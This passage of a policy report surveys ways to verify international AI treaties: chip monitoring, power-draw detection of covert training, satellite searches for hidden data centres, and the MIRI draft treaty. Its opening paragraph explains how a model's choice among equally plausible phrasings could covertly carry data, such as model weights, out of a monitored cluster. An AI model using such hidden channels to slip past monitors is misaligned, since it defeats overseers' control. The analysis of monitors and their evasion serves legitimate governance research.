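Recording is meant to make a forbidden model useless by keeping it inside the cluster, though it does not stop the cluster from training one. A model can often phrase an answer in several equally plausible ways, and the choice between them can carry hidden information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would escape notice. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three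 days. They expect exact re-running to close most of this gap. Recording also works only if the operator has no other way to send signals out of the building, which the device cannot check.

### Processors that guard the chips

In the most ambitious proposals, an add-on processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip if anybody breaks in. The processor could save snapshots, limit which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or stop work when a licence expires. Unlike the other methods, it could in principle work without inspectors knowing where the chip is. A software update could also give it new rules, which would help a treaty last as the technology changes.

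All of that depends on two rival states trusting the same hardware. A flaw that one state secretly inserted could disable the monitoring on every chip at once, and nobody can repair such a flaw once the chips are in use. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 Oxford survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Add-on processors can be slower and simpler than redesigned AI chips, which makes them easier to examine.

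### Why inference can look like training

A rule that permits inference but forbids large training runs is hard to check, because both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, often on the same chips. They differ in how the chips' activity varies over time and in how much the chips communicate, but a state can change both if it accepts a loss of speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that making training 20 percent slower might be enough to disguise it, which would add about six days to the 29-day run. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, which is inference.

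Researchers began to test this in 2026 by measuring the electricity that chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari. Both used labelled examples to teach software to distinguish training from other work, and the software was 97 to 98 percent accurate. Detection fell below 50 percent for some disguises that the software had not seen before, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with a second test.

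Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, then tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on his own recordings. The version trained to recognise disguises caught every example of training that ran alongside inference, but it also labelled all the prompt-reading as training. Prompt-reading is the first stage of inference, when the model processes a user's question, and it works a chip harder than writing the answer does. The other version labelled most of the prompt-reading correctly but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

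His own method follows an idea from Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors first record the chip's electric current while it does permitted work, then flag any current that looks different. On one Nvidia H200, this check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds, without needing any examples of training.

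The check depends on the quality of the original recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor normally raises constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator trains during the recording, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm for later training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording and to test the monitor regularly with training they run themselves.

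The test was also small compared with what a treaty would monitor. It used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not try disguises designed to defeat his method. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could investigate only when thousands of chips trigger alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody knows yet how well that would work. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, so operators would have to declare every job, including those unrelated to AI.

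### How close the methods are to use

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart published rough estimates of how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | What it needs | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and training transcripts | Reports from owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between pods | Network equipment, inspections and cameras | High | Under 1 year |
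| Compute accounting | Verified records of nearly all chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Signatures of permitted work | Sensors and temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Partial re-running | Transcripts and a trusted cluster | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure add-on processors | New hardware that both sides trust | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates cover how long the work would take once someone starts it, so they don't predict when it will be finished. For example, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the signature check would take less than two years. Two years later, Kimpson could find no earlier experimental study of a version that uses sensors outside the chip, and his own study was a laboratory test on a single chip.

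*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), written by a group mostly from RAND, a US research organisation, is the broadest of the recent studies. It draws on 18 expert interviews and considers uses of thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which, in its full form, could verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors outside them combined with re-running computations. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

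Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but that may be truer of the three technical layers than of the three that depend on people. A government that can keep its staff loyal weakens all three of the layers that depend on people. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and all were independent, together they would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. If the three that depend on people succeeded or failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the chance of missing it would be 25 percent.

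Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the third major study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, in the same month. It introduced the "digital perimeter", which keeps a verifiable record of a cluster's traffic and is one of the ideas behind the ICML design. All three studies propose using the network to monitor chips whose own reports cannot be trusted. Scher and Thiergart would use it to slow data down, while the other two studies would use it to capture data.

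The studies differ more on how much work remains. Scher and Thiergart say compute accounting could be ready in under a year. Baker and colleagues list several of the pieces it depends on as open problems, such as estimating how fast a given job should run and detecting code written to deceive a re-run. They give no timeline in their summary, but they say the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart's estimate is plausible for a basic system that honest companies could use, but less so for one that has to withstand a hostile government.

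Estimates for hardware vary for similar reasons. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the add-on processor could be designed and tested in less than two years. Making enough of them and fitting them to existing chips could take another year. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to build a demonstration of their recording device in a few months, but they had no hardware to show when they published. A device that two governments trust would come well after a demonstration.

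Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that governments could start them with little preparation, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 300 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the sampling formula gives about a 95 percent chance that somebody will. The chance falls to 26 percent if only 30 people know.

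*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat a verification system before a real violator does. Baker et al. and Cankaya et al. have since called for it too. Until experts have done this, estimates of when a method will be ready mainly show how soon it could work against a party that follows the rules.

### What access can replace

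Scher and Thiergart hope that inspectors can stand in for missing technology, and for some tasks that hope is well founded. At a declared site, inspectors can already count chips, install cameras, trace the cables between chips, see which chips have no power, and compare the building's electricity use with what its equipment should draw.

Access is less useful for finding out what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart note that reading the code would let inspectors classify the work without years of research, but warn that inspectors may not be sure the chips run the code they read. More inspectors would not solve that problem or make a forged transcript easier to recognise. Access and technology also depend on each other. Kimpson's sensor works only if somebody can watch the first recording, and a trusted cluster needs guards from both sides.

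A state may also refuse to let foreign inspectors read its code, since that would expose secrets. Methods that reveal less, such as hashes and trusted clusters, need the most development.

A treaty could reduce the problem by prohibiting fast links between pods outside a few closely monitored data centres, much as the Iran deal limited where enrichment could take place. Inspectors elsewhere would then not have to decide whether a job was training or inference, because an unauthorised cable would itself be a violation.

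## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can only check chips they know about, so a developer with a secret data centre has no need to forge a transcript or disguise training as inference. In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding such sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models take less compute to train.

One approach to verification is to require monitoring of any set of chips large enough to break an agreement. This involves three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring as they leave the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips.

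Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones will remain possible even if the threshold falls a long way, partly because they assume that an intensive monitoring regime would work and that governments would accept it. If monitors cannot tell what a known site is doing, they can cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, governments can stop production at the few factories that make them. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, since inspectors have to check more of them. They can still make those checks, but they can't inspect a data centre they haven't found.

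If no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors only have to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins. Proposals give this search less attention than other tasks. All eight proposals in the study include measures for controlling monitored chips, but for two of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the study lists no measures for finding hidden sites, although both would ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

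### What is visible from outside

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat. At that size, operators remove the heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and satellites can photograph both. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations.

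Smaller sites look more ordinary, as these figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Standard air-conditioning units | Any mid-size business (the whole site fits in a 12-metre container) |

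Electricity records are a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Monitors would also need electricity companies to share their records.

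The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes mainly from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published software that identifies satellite images of data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

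Monitors would also have a harder task than the one the software was given, because they would have to search a whole country. If a country has a million commercial buildings and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, monitors will have 1,000 sites to rule out. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres don't appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the size at which the classifier began to fail.

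The limit will also shift as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment rather than compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,700. If a later chip does twice as much work per watt, the same site will be able to run the equivalent of more than 15,000 H100s.

### Chips without a known owner

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' research and news reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers not individually named in the data, and 3.4 million to a mixed group of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could trace much of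 this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the mixed group by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. That error was as large as the study's entire estimate of unaccounted-for chips, so its estimate of one million is only a rough guide.

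Most of the mixed group is probably not hidden. It includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data centres, along with government-backed projects, ordinary companies and the US national laboratories. Smuggled chips are a greater concern, because records show the first buyer rather than the real user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

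A monitor can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's ownership data do not record the country, and the sites it had identified when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote held only 15 percent of the world total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and by August 2026 its *AI Data Centers* covered 75. Governments with access to company records should do much better.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

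Four of the eight proposals limit training compute, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). The table gives their limits as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
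|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of threshold greatly affects what a hidden cluster could do. The next table shows this report's own calculations, which assume H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

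| Training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a post announcing their study, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a violator can use fewer chips by training for longer. A year-long run would need about 80 H100s for 10^24 FLOP, 800 for 10^25, 8,000 for 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27. By the 10,000-chip threshold, monitors could enforce a ban at 10^27 if nobody actively hides a site, but not at 10^24 or 10^25, because the clusters involved are too small to find.

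The lower bans are still useful. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP and a treaty bans training above 10^24. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would break the treaty within three days but would need eight years to train the dangerous model. The low ban also gives monitors a clear violation to act on long before the danger arises. The 10,000-chip limit should therefore be compared with the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is unknown.

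The compute needed for a given capability will fall. If it drops threefold a year, a run that would take eight years if started now would take about 107 days for a violator who starts in three years. If it drops sixfold a year, the run would take 13 days. A hidden project might gain less, since some improvements help small clusters less than large ones and a treaty could restrict research on better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how far such restrictions would slow the decline but suggest it as a topic for further work.

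The limits on cluster speed would also cover clusters that may be too small to detect. If each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, the ban in *A Narrow Path* begins at roughly 10,000 chips, right at the estimated detection limit. Its licensing rule begins at about 100 chips, and the one in *Keep the Future Human* at about 1,000. The draft treaty would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a number that draws about 20 kilowatts. To find clusters this small, monitors would depend on sales records and on owners coming forward.

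### When a state hides a site deliberately

Most of these estimates assume that nobody tries to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state does, monitors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They describe this range as very uncertain. A hidden cluster at the upper end could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months, so detection alone would no longer be enough to enforce even the most permissive ban in the table.

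Hiding a data centre from a particular detection method means removing the sign that the method relies on. For example, a site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state may be able to power a large site covertly. Monitors do better with several methods that rely on unrelated signs, because evading one does little to evade the others.

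The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint monitoring. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

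That is 20,000 to 280,000 of the current stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of one million would be about 5 percent. The lower estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently, while the higher one counts only what public records leave unexplained.

In Plan A, the median estimate of hidden compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the deal comes later, when the world has many more chips. If a violator can hide a roughly constant share of them, each year of delay lets it hide more compute. The AI Futures Project still expects a hidden project of this size to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That forecast depends on Plan A's strict limits on algorithmic progress. Without them, the same chips would become useful much sooner.

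### Data centres under the sea

Baker and colleagues warned that underwater data centres would be hard to find through inspections and satellite images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model in one. It considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. A partly submerged facility off Shanghai, one of the few now operating, was using only 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

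Power and cooling are manageable for a data centre on the seabed, but maintenance is a serious obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or clean a connector, but they would have to bring a sealed capsule up from the seabed to do the same, so the operator would need a great deal of spare equipment.

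Teague and colleagues conclude that such a site is possible but makes sense only for a well-resourced state that values secrecy over cost and speed. Once it was running, satellites would probably not detect it, and underwater microphones would have to be fairly close to pick it up. Construction would be much easier to detect, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs, and monitors can track them. A state that finished construction before a treaty began would avoid this check, though repair ships might still reveal the site.

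According to the paper, a violator would find it easier to build a data centre underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building than to put it at sea. Monitors with limited resources should therefore concentrate on land. A treaty could cover the sea by letting monitors track cable ships and survey the seabed where both sides agree.

### Splitting a run between small sites

A violator might not need a large site. In distributed training, several data centres train one model and exchange updates over ordinary long-distance connections. Newer methods reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps or by compressing what it sends. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that a Google DeepMind method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

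In the previous section's example, the full set of updates took up 810 gigabytes, which would take 1.8 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A 29-day run would have time for fewer than 400 such exchanges. With a hundredth of the data, each exchange would take about a minute, and the run would have time for more than 38,000. The DeepMind result shows a saving in bandwidth, but it does not show that anyone can train a frontier model across many small sites without losing much speed.

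If low-bandwidth training works at scale, a violator could combine several small sites and would no longer be limited by the size of the largest one that monitors could miss. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same total compute as one site with 10,000, and each of the smaller sites looks like a supermarket from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that low-bandwidth training would also let developers use consumer graphics chips, which their study leaves out and most proposals would not track.

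The more undeclared sites there are, the more likely monitors are to find at least one. If they have a 3 percent chance of finding any one site, and the chances are independent, they have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of ten sites and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100. Finding one would be enough to prove a violation, but the operator could carry on with the other 99.

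### Informers, spies and purchase records

Human sources can tell monitors what a building is for, which a photograph may not show. Scher and Thiergart list whistleblowers, interviews, spies and accidental leaks. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. Two would also monitor where AI researchers work, presumably because a secret project has to hire researchers, and their disappearance from public research could attract attention.

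Small sites employ fewer people, so leaks are less likely. But they also take longer to finish a given run, and a secret gets harder to keep over time. In the previous section's example, there was a 26 percent chance that one of 30 people would report a forbidden run. If that is the chance for each year, it rises to 91 percent over the eight years that 10,000 H100s would need for 10^27 FLOP. The same chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, leaving staff little time to change their minds and report it, so whistleblowers are most useful against long projects.

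Purchase records can reveal chips in numbers too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. However, these buyers left a public record, which a secret military programme would try to avoid. Baker and colleagues suggest looking beyond chips to the many other specialised components a data centre needs, whose suppliers may also keep records.

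Intelligence agencies can combine all of these sources with intercepted communications. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site monitors can find depends largely on how well the agencies do this. Outsiders can't judge the agencies' skill from public information. An agency may be reluctant to share its evidence with a treaty body, because that could reveal an informant or a method. If it withholds the evidence, the accused state could dismiss the charge as invented.

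A good tip helps only if inspectors can act on it quickly. Under the Iran deal, resolving a dispute over access to a suspected site could take up to 24 days. A state could hardly dismantle a 100-megawatt data centre in that time without the work showing up in satellite images, but it could drive away a container of 100 H100s in an afternoon. For small sites, a treaty would need a right to inspect within hours, which is close to the inspections at any time and place that the United States itself did not want to accept in 1987.

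## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully specified proposal for halting AI development. It contains 15 draft articles, with the reasoning behind each, and would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the verification study by Scher and Thiergart.

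The draft treaty would postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think learning to do so could take decades. Developers do not write a model's goals into it, and nobody can yet read its weights well enough to tell how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could plausibly cause human extinction, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

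The draft treaty is meant to halt development well before it becomes dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build one. The Iran deal similarly avoided the question of intentions by restricting where enrichment could take place.

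### A council of two

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other states. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a compute threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each council member could veto any of the technical body's decisions.

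The draft grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A companion version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of 15 that decides mostly by majority. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. But either of the two governments on that council could refuse if algorithms improved and the technical body wanted to lower a threshold permanently.

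Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore gives other governments a reason to join by letting members own AI chips and use them for permitted work under monitoring, while non-members generally cannot buy them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

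They also sketch a six-stage path, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance, much as in the modest bargain Daley considers. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence under supervision.

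A gradual start suits governments that are not yet worried enough to halt. But it also gives companies time to train stronger models and governments time to hide chips. Scher gives both as reasons a late treaty might fail.

### The limits and the reasons for them

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training runs above 10^23 FLOP on models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Owners must place any set of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where monitors check how the chips are used.

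Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s manage

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about five years.

| Training compute | Rule above this level | 16 H100s at 40% utilisation | On the draft's assumptions | Cost at $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilisation |
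|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days | $14,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 73 days | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years | $1.4 million |

The draft's times are shorter because they assume 50 percent utilisation and the faster 8-bit format. Developers could not stay under a limit by switching formats, because the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

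The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP sets the limit a little below the compute used to train models near the frontier in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues did not expect models below that limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. Arms control treaties have set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

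Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to pass that level by accident. Monitoring runs above that level would also let the technical body test how capable models of a given size had become, and so whether algorithms were still improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests adjusting its own threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

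The limit for older models exists because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models that no authority can recall, but the limit could stop anyone from improving them much. Small clusters threaten this ban more than any other in the draft, since a legal, unmonitored set of 16 H100s could break it within six months. The draft's definitions also leave open whether several runs on the same model count together. If they do not, a developer could stay within the limit by splitting a long run into short ones.

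The limit of sixteen H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. In his August 2025 talk, Scher still set the limit at eight chips, and the draft would allow a return to that number. Owners would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities, but according to an appendix, registration of the smallest clusters is expected to last into the second year.

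The chip limit works only if nobody combines small clusters. A hundred sets of 16 H100s that trained one model together without losing speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so combining them this way would be illegal, but nobody would monitor the individual sets.

The approval rule may be the heaviest burden on ordinary researchers. Anyone whose training run costs more than about $14,000 would have to show the technical body all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The technical body could exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Without an exemption, a dispute between the United States and China could stop a small university project anywhere in the world. In the companion version, a project may normally go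 ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

### Limits on research

A cap on compute does not stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep that capability out of reach of unmonitored chips, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually monitors would have to watch consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the assumed rate.

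In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, so a ban at 10^24 leaves a thousandfold margin. At the current rate, efficiency triples every year, which would use up that margin in 6.3 years. If research limits halved the pace, so that two years brought as much progress as one does now, the margin would last 12.6 years. For a halt of 30 years, the yearly gain in efficiency would have to fall to about 26 percent.

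The draft therefore restricts work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training and on better AI chips, including how to manufacture them. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would cover any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI, as well as research into approaches other than machine learning. The draft's narrower rule would be easier for researchers to accept but harder to apply, because officials would have to decide which improvements are significant.

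Verifying these limits would mostly require monitoring people. Monitors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Inspectors at approved training runs would also check that the code used only methods from an official list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

The number of AI researchers is small enough for monitors to interview them regularly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take 50 interviewers, if each held 200 interviews a year. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences at the same rate would take 700.

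Getting honest answers is harder, because the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview, and a scientist in a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He and his colleagues also concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

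Tracking researchers also works only while humans do the research. Scher warns that if AI systems did most of it, monitors would instead have to find out whether anyone was using such a system to improve AI, which looks much harder.

A research ban might also violate the US constitution. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen came up with it. The constitutionality of this rule remains unsettled because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

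### After a suspected breach

Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like an undeclared data centre in China. The United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the council agrees, China has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

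If the council decided at once, inspectors would enter the site after about six days, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the council needs consensus, so China could veto an inspection on its own territory. China would also have a say in who the inspectors are. In the companion version, a majority of the 15 council members could order the inspection.

Scher and colleagues add a safeguard that does not depend on the council. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using their own intelligence services and all the information the technical body holds. This would help the US government judge how worried to be, but it would not give anyone physical access to a suspected site.

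The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. In the earlier example of a satellite search, monitors had 1,000 suspicious buildings to rule out. If they chose 20 at random, they would have a 2 percent chance of finding a single hidden site. If intelligence narrowed the list to 50, the chance would rise to 40 percent.

The draft treaty requires operators of declared sites to switch off chips if the technical body cannot tell whether those chips are doing forbidden work. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. The treaty can therefore take effect before researchers have finished the verification methods, and the rule gives chip owners a reason to help develop them.

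The technical body must decide how much doubt to accept, which is difficult while violators can probably still get around the technical checks. A strict body might shut down many data centres on the first day, while a lenient one would let chips run on weak evidence of compliance. Either government could also veto an order to switch off its own data centres.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. States may take these actions against members and non-members, normally only after trying sanctions and appealing to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

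A state needs the council's approval for an inspection, but with credible evidence it may take a Protective Action without that approval. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre but could attack the data centre without it. The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but the consensus rule means a member could block a finding against itself.

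Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they expect clear threats to deter better than unspoken ones. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though they note that precedents show a measure is possible without showing that it works. The strikes also ended inspections at the bombed sites. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so the threat is most believable against weaker states, which are less likely to build superintelligence first.

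### Inspections that no state has to request

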